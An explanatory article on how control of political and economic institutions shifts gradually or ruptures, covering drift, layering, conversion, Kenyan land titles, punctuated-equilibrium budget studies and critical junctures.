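# Gradual institutional change and when it ends in rupture

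## What counts as institutional change, and what counts as a rupture?

Institutional change is change in the rules that govern a state, an economy or an organisation, and in the means of enforcing them. Political scientists care about it largely because these rules determine who gets to make decisions. In the more common account, institutions stay much the same for long periods until a shock such as a war, a revolution or a change of regime disrupts them. Newer research studies changes so small that each one looks like routine upkeep, although together they can leave an institution serving different people for different purposes.

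A group that controls an institution can lose it through small steps, each of which looks like continuity at the time. Sometimes the steps end in a sharp break, but in other cases there is no break and historians cannot name the year in which control passed. Specialists also have trouble recognizing this kind of change. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on the economies of rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended either to understate change or to treat all of it as minor adjustment that kept the existing system going.

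### Institutions and the means of controlling them

Definitions of an institution vary in breadth. In *What Are Institutions*, Hodgson (2006) includes any established system of social rules that structures how people deal with one another, including money, language, table manners and law. The examples in Hall and Taylor's *The Three New Institutionalisms* range from the rules of a constitution to the operating procedures of a bureaucracy and the conventions of trade unions. A question about control needs a slightly narrower definition, because no one controls table manners or can lose control of them to a rival. Here, an institution is a set of formal or informal rules, with the means of enforcing them, that shapes behaviour over a long time.

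A residents' parking scheme is an everyday example of an institution. Only permit holders may park in the street, a warden fines anyone else who does, and people have bought houses and cars expecting the scheme to last.

Enforcement is whatever gets people to follow a rule when they would rather not, in this case the warden's fines. If the council stops paying the warden, most of the institution is gone even though the sign stays up. Some theories treat compliance as part of what an institution is, so enforcement hardly comes up. Mahoney and Thelen, whose theory of gradual change is the standard one, treat compliance as something that varies and that people fight over. In one of their examples, American workplace safety law stayed the same from one president to the next, but results on the ground varied greatly depending on how vigorously the agency enforced it.

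Discretion is the leeway people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules they apply. A parking warden has to decide whether a van with its doors open is "unloading". An official who pays unemployment benefit has to decide whether a claimant is "actively seeking work", and the same wording can produce quite different benefit systems depending on whether officials are strict or lenient. Mahoney and Thelen doubt that better drafting could ever eliminate discretion, because no rule can foresee every situation and the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it.

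Veto possibilities are the means by which defenders of the status quo can block a change. If a council needs the consent of the residents' association to alter a parking scheme, the association has a veto. Veto power can come from one strong actor or from a long series of points at which a proposal may fail. It is usually limited to particular policy areas. An independent central bank, for example, may be able to stop a change in financial rules but have no say over pensions.

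Causes of change can come from outside the institution (exogenous) or from inside it (endogenous). If a hospital opens nearby and visitors' cars fill the street, the cause is exogenous. The cause is endogenous if the parking permit scheme works so well that it attracts families with two cars, until there are more permits than spaces. Gerschewski (2021), in *Erosion or decay?*, compares exogenous change to wind or water wearing down a stone, and endogenous change to a radioactive element disintegrating according to its half-life. He prefers to keep "erosion" for the first kind and "decay" for the second, but he concedes that most writers use "erosion" for gradual loss from any source, and the wider usage is hard to avoid.

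Whether a cause is exogenous or endogenous also depends on where one draws the institution's boundary. The new hospital is exogenous to the parking scheme but endogenous to the city's planning system, which approved it. Gerschewski therefore makes drawing that boundary the analyst's first task. Both internal and external causes can produce slow or sudden change.

### Process and result

Streeck and Thelen classified institutional change by whether it was incremental or abrupt, and whether the institution afterward was in substance the old one or a new one. Thelen (2009) reprinted the table of these categories in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*.

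| Process of change | Result: continuity | Result: discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Reproduction by adaptation | Gradual transformation |
| Abrupt | Survival and return | Breakdown and replacement |

Most theories of institutional change focused on breakdown and replacement, in which old rules collapse and new ones take their place, as happened to the political institutions of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Reproduction by adaptation is the opposite: small adjustments keep an institution working. Research on the "varieties of capitalism" has supplied many examples. In countries such as Germany, employers built their production strategies around coordinated wage bargaining and shared vocational training, so, the argument goes, they have reason to repair these arrangements under pressure rather than abandon them.

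The remaining two cells don't fit the usual picture. Thelen found that many of Germany's economic institutions survived the country's several changes of regime, defeat in two world wars and foreign occupation in the twentieth century. This suggests that shocks don't reliably remake institutions. "Survival and return" describes cases like this, in which much the same institution exists after an abrupt disturbance.

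Her main example of gradual transformation is the same country's vocational training system. The system was built around a law that an authoritarian government passed in 1897, which gave no role to industry or organised labour. If anything, the law was meant to weaken the unions by supporting independent artisans as a political counterweight to a revolutionary working class. By the late twentieth century, the system had become a pillar of partnership between employers and unions. According to Thelen, the most important revisions accumulated gradually, outside the great historical breaks. The change came partly from within the system. The unions had at first opposed training based in firms, but according to Mahoney and Thelen, their ranks filled with workers who had earned their credentials that way, and the unions came to want a share in running the system more than they wanted to abolish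 it.

So the size of a shock is a poor guide to the size of the change, and a quiet period doesn't prove that little is changing. But while small changes are still going on, the two cells in the top row look alike. When Thelen wrote, two camps of scholars were looking at many of the same changes in German capitalism. One camp saw adaptation that might even strengthen the model, while the other thought the model was wearing out. To tell the two apart, Thelen looked at the coalition that supports an institution. If different actors now support it for their own purposes, it has been transformed, even where much of its old form survives.

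The table assigns each episode to one row, which limits its use for the puzzle at the start. A long erosion that ends in a sudden break begins in the top row and finishes in the bottom one, and the table does not explain how it gets from one to the other.

### Three tests for a rupture

A rupture is a change in who can make and enforce decisions. The change is fast by the institution's usual standards, and the losers cannot undo it through the old rules. Each part of this definition can be used to test whether a change is a rupture. "Breakdown and replacement" is too loose a definition, because an institution can break with its past in many ways that have little to do with control.

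Whether a change is fast depends on how often the institution usually changes. A change that takes two years is slow for a committee that revises its procedures every session, but very fast for a constitution that a country amends once in a generation.

A change meets the test of control only if the power to decide and enforce has moved, so size alone is not enough. A steep new tax is not a rupture if the usual legislature voted for it. Neither is a landslide election, because the rule that the winner governs has not changed.

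The last test for a rupture is whether the change removes the procedures that could have reversed it. If a government takes emergency powers overnight and parliament ends them by an ordinary vote three months later, control has shifted quickly, but the losers have regained it by a route the old rules provided. If the government had closed parliament first, that route would no longer have existed. A rupture need not be permanent. Even if an army or an uprising later restores the old order, the original event was still a rupture, because nobody could have reversed it through the procedures it abolished.

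The Soviet and East European collapse easily passes all three tests. Communist parties had governed for about seventy years in the Soviet Union and about forty in most of its allies, and between 1989 and the end of 1991 they lost their monopoly on power. Other people took command of officials, police and armies. The parties had no procedure for undoing the change, because they no longer made the appointments. The Soviet hardliners who tried to reverse it in August 1991 sent tanks into Moscow but gave up within three days.

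The change in German vocational training was clearly not a rupture. Control did shift, since the unions gained a say that the law of 1897 was not intended to give them. But the shift took most of a century, through successive revisions at the system's ordinary pace. That is too slow for a rupture, however complete the transformation was.

The decline of monarchy is harder to classify. Mahoney and Thelen cite it as an instance of slow change, in which monarchs repeatedly failed to defend the old arrangements as parliaments gained power, until the institution was a vestige. The tests of control and of the way back leave little to dispute, since no modern constitutional monarch could recover personal rule by royal prerogative. Speed is harder to judge because some parts of the decline were much faster than others. In England, James II fled in 1688, and within about a year Parliament had put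 William and Mary on the throne and outlawed the suspension of laws without its consent. James's supporters could contest this only by arms, which they continued to do for more than fifty years. The crown's practical power to choose its own ministers, by contrast, declined over roughly a century and a half. The events of 1688 and 1689 look like a rupture and the loss of power over ministers does not, so whether the decline as a whole counts as one depends on how long a period is considered.

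### The problem of time scale

Whether a change looks gradual or abrupt can depend on the period over which it is measured. Suppose that a parliament takes over a king's decisions at half a percentage point a year for 98 years, then takes 30 points in the next two. In those two years control shifts at 15 points a year, thirty times the earlier pace, and anyone living through them would call it a revolution. Over the whole century, the king loses 49 points and then 30, an average of about 0.8 points a year, and the same events look gradual.

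A long timescale can also make gradual change look sudden. Ten years is one per cent of a thousand-year history, so a historian working on that scale may reasonably describe a ten-year transfer of power as sudden. But the people who lived through those ten years had two or three national elections, many court cases, and time to organise.

Capoccia and Kelemen faced the same problem in *The Study of Critical Junctures* when they defined critical junctures, the short periods in which actors' choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. They judged the length of an episode relative to the length of the effects that follow. A decade may count as brief if the outcome of interest comes a century later, but not if it comes after one year. This works well for historians but less well for anyone trying to recognise a rupture as it happens, because they don't yet know how long the effects will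 last. Measuring against the institution's past pace avoids this problem but requires deciding how much of the past to count as usual. It is safest to fix that baseline before looking at the episode, and to take the unit of time from the institution's own calendar, such as the interval between elections or budget rounds. The losing side can respond at those points, so the intervals between them come closer than any round number of years to what "fast" means for someone who is losing control.

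Whether a change counts as a rupture depends as much on which institution is examined as on which period. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that a turning point for one institution need not be one for another, even when the two are connected. A country's party system can be in flux while its type of regime remains stable. In Germany, 1945 was as complete a rupture for the state as any in the twentieth century, but only an interruption for the training system.

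### Three outcomes

Once the institution and the baseline are fixed, a gradual loss of control can end in three ways. It can end in rupture, when a step passes all three tests. It can also run to completion without a rupture, as the crown's loss of power over its ministers did. The loss still becomes irreversible, but so gradually that no single step makes it so, and the losers may end up no better off than after a rupture. The third outcome is reversal, in which the losing side recovers the control it had lost.

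Reversals are easy to overlook because histories of change tend to start from a change and work backwards. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that this biases the comparison. They cite Capoccia's work on Europe between the world wars, which compared democracies that broke down with others that came close but recovered, in part because governing elites took key decisions in time. A study of the breakdowns alone could not have shown which decisions mattered. Erosion that is still under way calls for similar caution. It has not yet reached any of the three outcomes, so the lack of a break so far does not make it a case of change "completed without rupture".

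## How can control shift while the rules stay in place?

A group can lose control of an institution even if nobody repeals its rules. The people who interpret the rules, apply them or pay for enforcement can change what the rules do in practice. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen try to predict what form such a change will take and who will drive it.

### The gap between a rule and its enforcement

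The theory starts from the claim that institutions distribute power and resources unequally. Those who benefit from a rule want it to last, but to keep it stable they have to continually hold on to their allies, get ambiguities settled in their favour and make sure someone enforces it.

Outside events can shift the balance of power, but so can the institution's own operation. The institution may divide its beneficiaries, or treat a disadvantaged group so badly that its members organise. People also belong to several institutions at once, so those who lose under one may use their standing in another to change the first.

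Mahoney and Thelen explain where gradual change begins by looking at compliance, particularly the gap between a rule and how it is interpreted or enforced. One of their examples is the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress set up a commission on equal employment but made it weak as part of a compromise. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges interpreted the law broadly, and the weak statute became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

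Another example is Social Security, the American public pension system. Franklin Roosevelt financed it from contributions so that populist politicians could not expand it recklessly. Decades later, the same provisions served different people by protecting the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

Loose enforcement also makes it harder to tell who wins and who loses from a rule. An employer who dislikes a labour law may stop opposing it once the inspectors stop coming. The employer's interest in the law depends on how officials enforce it, so that interest can change while the text stays the same.

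### Five modes of change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change: drift, layering, conversion and displacement. They take these from Streeck and Thelen, who also included a fifth, exhaustion.

Drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated the rule. For example, as people in Japan moved to the cities, the Liberal Democratic Party avoided reallocating parliamentary seats to match, which helped it stay dominant.

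Population growth can decide who governs even when the electoral law stays the same. Suppose a country has one rural and one urban district, each with 300,000 voters and ten seats, which parties share in proportion to their votes. A party with 70 per cent support in the countryside and 40 per cent in the city has 55 per cent of all votes and 11 of the 20 seats. Then the city grows to 900,000 voters, while support in each district stays the same. The party now has only 47.5 per cent of the votes, but it keeps its 11 seats and its parliamentary majority because the law still gives each district ten seats.

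Drift suits people who can block a law but could not pass one. Jacob Hacker, who developed the concept in his work on American social policy, treated it as a strategy. In *When do institutions “bite”?* (2016), Capoccia summarises the idea as deliberately leaving old rules unadapted so that their effects will gradually change. For example, Congress left the American federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 through 2025, while consumer prices rose by about half, so the wage lost about a third of its purchasing power. Opponents would have struggled to pass a cut of that size, but they only had to block an increase.

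Layering adds new rules beside or on top of old ones, which changes how the old ones work. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of adding vouchers, which let parents spend public money at other schools, to a system of neighbourhood schools. Suppose a school district receives $10,000 for each of its 1,000 pupils. It spends $6 million on fixed costs and $4,000 on each pupil, so its budget balances. If vouchers draw away 100 pupils and their funding, income falls to $9 million but costs fall only to $9.6 million. The district has to cut about $670 per remaining pupil, which gives more families a reason to leave. The neighbourhood schools become harder to sustain even though their rules have not changed.

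In conversion, people deliberately reinterpret existing rules to serve new ends. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws, which aimed to strengthen the country's weak trade unions by giving workers more say in the workplace. The laws were a compromise within the left, and employers hostile to the unions used their ambiguities to set up firm-specific forms of representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them further. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) calls the two modes in its title "hidden faces of institutional change".

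Displacement is the replacement of old rules by new ones. A revolution can do this almost at once. It can also happen slowly, as in China and Cuba, where market institutions grew in competition with state-controlled ones. Each person who moves to the market weakens the older system a little, even if the government never announces its end.

Exhaustion happens when an institution overextends itself until it can no longer serve its purpose, as when the parking scheme attracts more cars than it has spaces. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, a study of the German welfare state and vocational training system, argues that both overextended their resources. Relations between the state, employers and unions, once balanced and consensual, became unequal and conflictual. The unions had earlier gained a share of control over the same training system, so a group may also gradually lose influence that it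 gained gradually. Mahoney and Thelen left exhaustion out of their scheme, so it does not predict when exhaustion will happen.

### What decides the mode

Mahoney and Thelen's prediction depends on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and whether the people who apply the rules have much discretion. The table gives the mode of change they expect in each situation, with the kind of actor they expect to drive it in brackets.

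| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering (subversives) | Drift (parasitic symbionts) |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement (insurrectionaries) | Conversion (opportunists) |

Strong veto powers make a rule hard to replace. They also make it hard to reinterpret openly, since defenders may be able to block changes in how officials apply it. Vetoes are less useful against additions. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions alongside. Vetoes are weaker still against drift, because defenders have to get changes adopted to stop it, and a veto only lets them block changes.

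Discretion matters because conversion depends on rules that people can plausibly read in more than one way. If the wording allows only one plausible reading, challengers have to add new rules or replace the existing ones.

Some of the theory's own examples fit the table badly. Japan's districts are a standard example of drift, yet a fixed number of seats per district leaves officials almost nothing to interpret. The same is true of a minimum wage set in dollars. Mahoney and Thelen's argument that drift goes with high discretion works better for lax enforcement, as when a workplace safety agency stops inspecting. "Drift" seems to cover both rules that go out of date and rules that officials neglect to enforce, and only neglect requires discretion.

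Conversion raises a similar problem, because Mahoney and Thelen expect it where vetoes are weak, but several of their examples come from the United States, where a bill can fail at many points. One is the constitutional clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. New readings of it supported labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s. Capoccia, citing Hacker and colleagues, notes that those who lose legislative battles may find courts and agencies especially attractive when powerful veto players make the formal rules hard to change. The same vetoes can then protect the new reading, because its opponents cannot easily legislate against it.

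Mahoney and Thelen could fairly reply that people who can veto legislation may not be able to veto what judges do. But they would then need to rate veto possibilities separately for a rule's text and for its application, which their table does not do.

The prediction is also hard to test. Capoccia notes that discretion is difficult to measure unless a rule sets a precise number. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) find the concept of drift useful for periods of gridlock but warn that it is hard to study empirically, because researchers have to document inaction that is hard to see.

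To show drift convincingly, researchers need a measure of the rule's effect over time, such as the gap between a party's share of votes and its share of seats. They also need a record of attempts to update the rule and of who blocked them, because otherwise they can't distinguish a deliberate strategy from forgetfulness. For layering, they could track the share of people or money that falls under the new rules. For conversion, the best evidence is probably the decisions of the courts, inspectors or managers who apply the old rules. In each case researchers would also need to record who makes the decisions, because an institution's effects can change a great deal while the same people run it.

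### How institutions block change

Capoccia's main objection is that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to reshape. In these theories, reformers are usually the central figures, and stable rules tend to mask ongoing drift or conversion. But much pressure for change comes to nothing, and Capoccia argues that institutions themselves help incumbents resist it in two ways.

One way to protect rules from reinterpretation is to use the same social categories consistently across many related laws. Capoccia expects judges and officials to be wary of reinterpreting a category that the public has come to accept through such repetition, because their reputations depend on respecting it. He takes a measure of this consistency from Lieberman and Singh's work on ethnicity, which looked at nine areas of policy, including censuses, identity cards and marriage law, and gave a country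 one point for each area in which the rules used ethnic categories.

His main example is West Germany. After the Second World War, the country distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". This distinction was part of the law on parties, associations, free expression and public employment. Officials enforced it unevenly and critics attacked it, but it stayed roughly the same for more than sixty years. In 2001 the government and parliament asked the Constitutional Court to ban the NPD, a far-right party. The case collapsed because the government had placed informers throughout the party. A majority of the judges still wanted to continue, but they fell short of the supermajority they needed.

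Incumbents can also resist change by controlling its timing. Public interest in reform tends to be brief, so those who decide when a proposal moves forward can wait until attention fades. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the press took an unusual interest in the rights of minority shareholders, and the government proposed to reduce large shareholders' protection. Negotiations with managers' associations took two years and produced a compromise much closer to the managers' position. By then the press had lost interest, and managers lobbied successfully to stop even the compromise from becoming law.

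These cases show that institutions can block change, but not how often they do. Capoccia accepts that deeply entrenched categories may eventually give way, as they did over women's suffrage. He also notes that delaying tactics have something in common with drift. Delay preserves an institution when circumstances are stable, but may preserve only its wording when they are changing. For example, a union that blocks every revision of a labour law loses influence as jobs move to firms the law doesn't cover, even though it keeps its veto. Judging whether a successful defence has kept control in the same hands therefore requires knowing what was happening outside the institution at the time.

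### The people who drive change

Mahoney and Thelen sort change agents into roles by whether they want to preserve an institution and whether they follow its rules. The same person may play different roles in different institutions.

| Agent | Wants to preserve the institution? | Follows its rules? | Usual allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionaries | No | No | Challengers |
| Symbionts | Yes | No | Supporters |
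| Subversives | No | Yes | Neither side |
| Opportunists | No fixed view | Sometimes | Either side |

Insurrectionaries openly try to get rid of an institution. They are more likely to appear when several institutions disadvantage the same people, who then have reason to see themselves as a group.

Symbionts benefit from an institution that other people made. Parasitic symbionts exploit it for private gain in ways that defeat its purpose, even though they depend on it. Mutualistic symbionts may break the letter of a rule, but they serve its purpose and widen its support. Symbionts can form odd alliances. In the 1950s, American progressives and fiscal conservatives both defended contributory financing for Social Security. Progressives thought it justified expanding the programme, while conservatives thought it would keep the programme from expanding too far.

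Subversives want to replace an institution but work within its rules and hide how much they want to change. Under the authoritarian rule that began in Brazil in 1964, health care was centralised and fragmented. The subversives were activists who wanted a universal system run by municipalities. They entered the existing institutions and began building one locally. The regime's effort to extend its reach into the countryside made this possible.

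Opportunists are not firmly committed to either preserving or changing an institution. Opposing it takes a lot of effort, so they usually leave it alone and use whatever possibilities it offers, which in practice helps keep it in place. When they do change it, they often do so by conversion, as when French employers used the Auroux laws for their own ends.

People's outward behavior therefore doesn't reliably show who threatens an institution. Subversives obey its rules and parasites want it to last, but either may damage it more than its declared enemies do.

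### From gradual change to rupture

Mahoney and Thelen try to explain gradual change, but they do not say when it will end in a sudden break. They describe only one of their four modes of change, displacement, as possibly abrupt. The other three leave the old rules formally in place, so they tend to shift control gradually.

A reinterpretation can still be sudden. In January 1890 the minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer roll calls, which left the House without a quorum. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, began to count silent members in the room as present. The Constitution's quorum requirement had not changed, but the minority had lost one of its main ways to block business. Control shifted quickly, but the old procedures still allowed the change to be reversed, and a new majority dropped Reed's practice the following year. A sudden conversion would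 pass all three tests for a rupture only if it also prevented such a reversal. A court might do this by ruling that an emergency clause allows a president to postpone elections indefinitely.

Subversives can make a break more likely to succeed by preparing a replacement in advance. The political scientist Paul Pierson compared their work to "termites in the basement", whose damage builds up slowly and comes to light all at once. In Brazil, the subversives' work became visible with the transition to democracy. By then, the advocates of municipal health care had years of local practice and did not need to design a new system from scratch. An observer who started with the transition would date the change too late.

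Opportunists affect how quickly a break happens. They support an institution by default while it looks secure, but they will join insurrectionaries who convince them that change is likely or even inevitable. Mahoney and Thelen cite Timur Kuran's work on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where the preferences people expressed in public changed dramatically once opposition seemed to reach a critical mass. Much of an institution's apparent support may therefore be conditional, and surveys or election results from before the break can badly overstate how firm that support is.

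Parasites can destroy an institution without meaning to. Onoma's *The Contradictory Potential of Institutions* traces how this happened to land documents in Kenya. The British colonial government introduced the documents in the early twentieth century to secure European settlers' land. It extended them to Africans in the 1950s, and the government of independent Kenya promoted them. By 1999 officials had issued 3.1 million titles. Landowners relied on the documents to keep out rival claimants, and banks accepted them as collateral, so powerful groups had good reason to defend the system.

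The documents were useful because people trusted them, which also made fake ones worth selling. In 1968 a firm called the Kenya Express Land and Estate Agent advertised fifty-acre plots in Kwale District for 1,170 shillings plus fees. The district commissioner's office told people who asked that the plots did not exist.

In the 1970s ambitious politicians adopted the method through land-buying companies, which had begun as a way for poor people to pool their money and buy farms. The companies sold shares that were not backed by land. In Nyeri District alone, 30,032 people reported in 1980 that company executives had defrauded them. Of the district's 73 known companies, 41 had directors under investigation, and the heads of the other 32 had disappeared.

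Land that a politician had promised but not yet handed over could be worth more to him than the money from its sale, because buyers who wanted their plots had to attend his rallies and vote as he wished. A document was supposed to guarantee a right to land whatever the holder's politics, but now the guarantee came from a politician, who could withdraw it. Control over who could hold land had shifted to politicians while the land registration laws remained in force.

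The decline was partly reversible. After Daniel arap Moi became president in 1978, he made the companies register all their shareholders and hand over land and titles, and he sent officials to do the work where executives would not. Onoma thinks Moi mainly wanted to break his rivals, some of whom had used the companies to organise against him. Moi's intervention suggests that the state could have enforced the rules earlier but chose not to.

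The relief ended when multiparty elections returned in the 1990s and senior figures in Moi's party adopted similar methods. In 1993 a minister, William ole Ntimama, called land titles "mere pieces of paper". By then, clashes over land had killed about 1,500 people and displaced 300,000.

Onoma's letters and newspaper reports show that the abuse of titles was already more than twenty years old when multiparty politics returned to Kenya in 1991, though many Kenyans blamed that return for the collapse of trust in titles. This evidence cannot show how far trust would have declined without the elections, and Onoma accepts that electoral competition gave senior leaders a new motive to join in the abuse. If trust runs out altogether, the fraud also stops being profitable, because nobody will buy a forged title once genuine ones are worthless. Dan Slater, another political scientist, called this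 "the tragedy of the con men".

The decline was too slow to count as a rupture for the country as a whole, but it looked different to the Gikuyu residents of Enoosupukia, in Narok District, who had refused to support the ruling party. Attackers drove them off their land. Leading politicians then vowed to keep displaced Gikuyu from returning to their farms until the communities had settled their political differences. The residents still held valid titles but could not use them to get the land back.

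## Why do some institutions stand still and then change all at once?

Kenya's land titles lost their value over several decades, but other institutions hardly change for years and then change a great deal within months. Political scientists explain this in two main ways. In models of punctuated equilibrium, an institution resists pressure for change until the pressure overcomes the resistance. In models of critical junctures, normal constraints briefly loosen, and the choices of a few people have lasting effects. The two accounts differ on when a long build-up of pressure should end in a break.

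### From fossils to public policy

The term "punctuated equilibrium" comes from palaeontology. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that species stay much the same for most of their existence, and that evolution happens mainly in short bursts. Collier and Munck (2022) write in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* that the political scientist Stephen Krasner played a central part in bringing the idea into the study of politics in the 1980s. At that stage it was mostly a metaphor. It described a pattern of long stability and sudden change, but a theory about species could not explain why a government would follow that pattern.

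Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a political explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of officials and organisations often dominates a field of policy, and that this "policy monopoly" lasts until outsiders draw wider attention to the issue. One of their cases was civilian nuclear power, where the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress decided most questions in the 1950s. Critics later took the issue to courts, regulators and state governments, and press coverage turned hostile. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the joint committee in 1977.

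### How friction turns steady pressure into jumps

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares governments to geological faults. The earth's plates push against each other all the time, but friction holds them in place until they slip. An earthquake is violent because pressure has built up, even if the plates were pushing no harder just before it. In government, friction is whatever makes decisions hard to reach, such as rules that require many people to agree or the fact that officials can attend to only a few issues at once.

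Suppose two towns charge residents for parking permits, and the cost of providing each permit rises by £1 a year. Northam raises its price every year. Southam's council finds the subject so painful that it raises the price only when it has fallen £10 below cost. After 30 years both towns have raised the price by £30, but Northam has done it in 30 steps and Southam in three, in years 10, 20 and 30.

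Costs rose by £1 in year 10, just as they had in year 9, so the events of that year don't explain Southam's increase. The time between jumps is the threshold divided by the yearly growth in pressure, here 10 ÷ 1 = 10 years. More friction makes changes rarer and larger. If the council could tolerate a gap of £20, it would act only once in the 30 years, with a rise of £20, and would end the period £10 behind.

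Suppose the towns were transferring control rather than raising a price. The total would be the same, but the step size would differ. Step size is how much power or control moves before the losing side can next respond. The losers could respond after losing one point in Northam, but only after losing ten in Southam.

Real thresholds are more complicated than Southam's. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that a war or an economic crisis can crowd other issues off the agenda, which raises the threshold for those issues, but can lower it for any issue that politicians link to the emergency. A government may also ignore a problem because the people affected voted for someone else, and a new government may then act on it. Friction also hinders cuts. Once a government has created an agency and made long-term commitments, it tends to keep spending after the original problem has eased.

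### What the budgets show

Researchers cannot measure pressure or friction directly, so they study the sizes of the changes governments make. If the theory is right about friction, governments should make many tiny changes, few moderate ones and a surprising number of huge ones.

Kurtosis measures this pattern. One calculates it by raising each change's distance from the average change to the fourth power, averaging the results, and dividing by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme changes a lot of weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Southam's 27 years of no change and three increases of £10 have a kurtosis of about 8.

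A few outliers can distort this figure, so researchers often prefer L-kurtosis, a more stable measure that is about 0.12 for a normal distribution. For example, yearly changes in each topic's share of bills introduced in the US Senate have an ordinary kurtosis of 66, which looks extraordinary, but an L-kurtosis of only 0.23.

Baumgartner and colleagues calculated both measures for 32 kinds of political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They expected little friction in elections and news coverage, more in parliamentary business, and the most in budgets. The table gives some of their L-kurtosis scores.

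| | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Bills and laws | 0.21–0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Budgets | 0.48–0.54 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.64 |

The American budget figures cover total spending from 1800 to 1994 and 62 spending categories from 1947 to 2003. The Danish series for central government spending runs from 1971 to 2003. Belgium has the highest score in the table, but that score is one of the least certain because the Belgian data contain only ten yearly changes.

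None of the 32 series was normally distributed, and budgets had by far the most extreme changes in all three countries. Among the other series, the evidence for friction is weaker. In the United States, an executive order needs only the president's signature, while a statute normally also needs majorities in both chambers. Yet both score 0.25 on the measure of extreme change, about the same as elections. The American system has many veto points, but its changes were not clearly more extreme than those in the two parliamentary systems.

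*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison to national budgets in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, as well as American states and Danish local governments. Budget changes in every case followed a power law, which means that large changes become rarer at a steady rate instead of almost vanishing as they do in a normal distribution. If the exponent of the power law is 2, changes above 40 per cent are a quarter as common as changes above 20 per cent. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. According to Workman (2024), researchers have since found the same general pattern in authoritarian regimes.

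Workman also reports a debate about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory means by a punctuation. One difficulty is that most of these studies pool many kinds of spending. Suppose that pension spending typically changes by 1 per cent a year and disaster relief by 20 per cent, with both sets of changes normally distributed. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 6, with a tall peak from pensions and long tails from disaster relief, even though neither programme has any punctuations. Total American spending is a single series, so pooling cannot explain its score of 0.54, but that series includes the Civil War and both world wars.

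Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the order of events. If Southam's three increases had come in consecutive years, the score would be the same. Stored pressure could therefore produce a high score, but so could a run of unrelated shocks or politicians copying one another. Baumgartner and colleagues take copying seriously because news coverage is punctuated too, even though editors can change topics easily. A better test would be whether longer quiet periods precede larger changes.

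Budgets have another limitation as evidence about control, because a legislature that doubles spending on roads can halve it again the next year. The budget studies are good evidence that governments often change policy in jumps, but they don't show how often those jumps change who makes the decisions or prevent a return to the old policy.

### Critical junctures

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea of critical junctures in 1967 to explain why Western European countries had such different party systems. They traced the differences to decisions and conflicts in a few much earlier periods. Later scholars linked the idea to path dependence, the tendency of a choice to become harder to reverse as people adapt to it.

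For Capoccia and Kelemen, a juncture is critical if actors' choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. They proposed two measures of how critical a juncture is. The probability jump is how far the juncture raises the probability of the outcome, with extra credit if the outcome ends up close to certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effects last relative to the juncture itself. One way to combine them is:

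criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from scoring highly just because they are old.

Suppose a month of negotiations raises the chance of a new regime from 0.1 to 0.6, and the regime takes power five years later. The probability part is 0.5 ÷ 1.51, or 0.33, and the time part is ln 60, or 4.1, so the score is about 1.36. Suppose instead that a one-hour meeting raises the chance from 0.9 to 0.95, ten hours before the regime takes power. The meeting may look more dramatic, but its score is only about 0.11 because the outcome was already nearly settled.

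Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody can observe the probabilities. They want scholars who disagree about which moment mattered to state their claims explicitly. They compare moments in the history of the European Union, whose treaties gradually came to work much like a constitution. Many accounts emphasise rulings of 1963 and 1964, in which the European Court of Justice held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and overrides conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen think an obscure clause in the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, was more critical.

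Article 177 let national judges ask the European court how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The article brought the court a steady flow of cases, and national judges found the court a useful ally in domestic disputes. By contrast, the doctrines of 1963 and 1964 took until 1979 to gain acceptance across the Community. The court had a constant interest in establishing them, so it could well have done so later if it had not in those years.

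If this is right, the governments gradually lost much of their control after making a choice they barely noticed. A critical juncture can therefore occur without a rupture, as a routine decision at the start of a slow transfer of power. The governments that made the decision may still have had years to reverse it.

### Junctures that end in no change

A juncture can also end with the old institution still in place. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses, and they account for them in their formula by using the lowest probability during the juncture. Suppose a democracy's chance of survival is 0.9 before a crisis, falls to 0.3 during it, and then returns to 0.9. The chance of survival rose by 0.6 from its lowest point, which reflects how much the decisions during the crisis mattered. A comparison of before and after would show no change.

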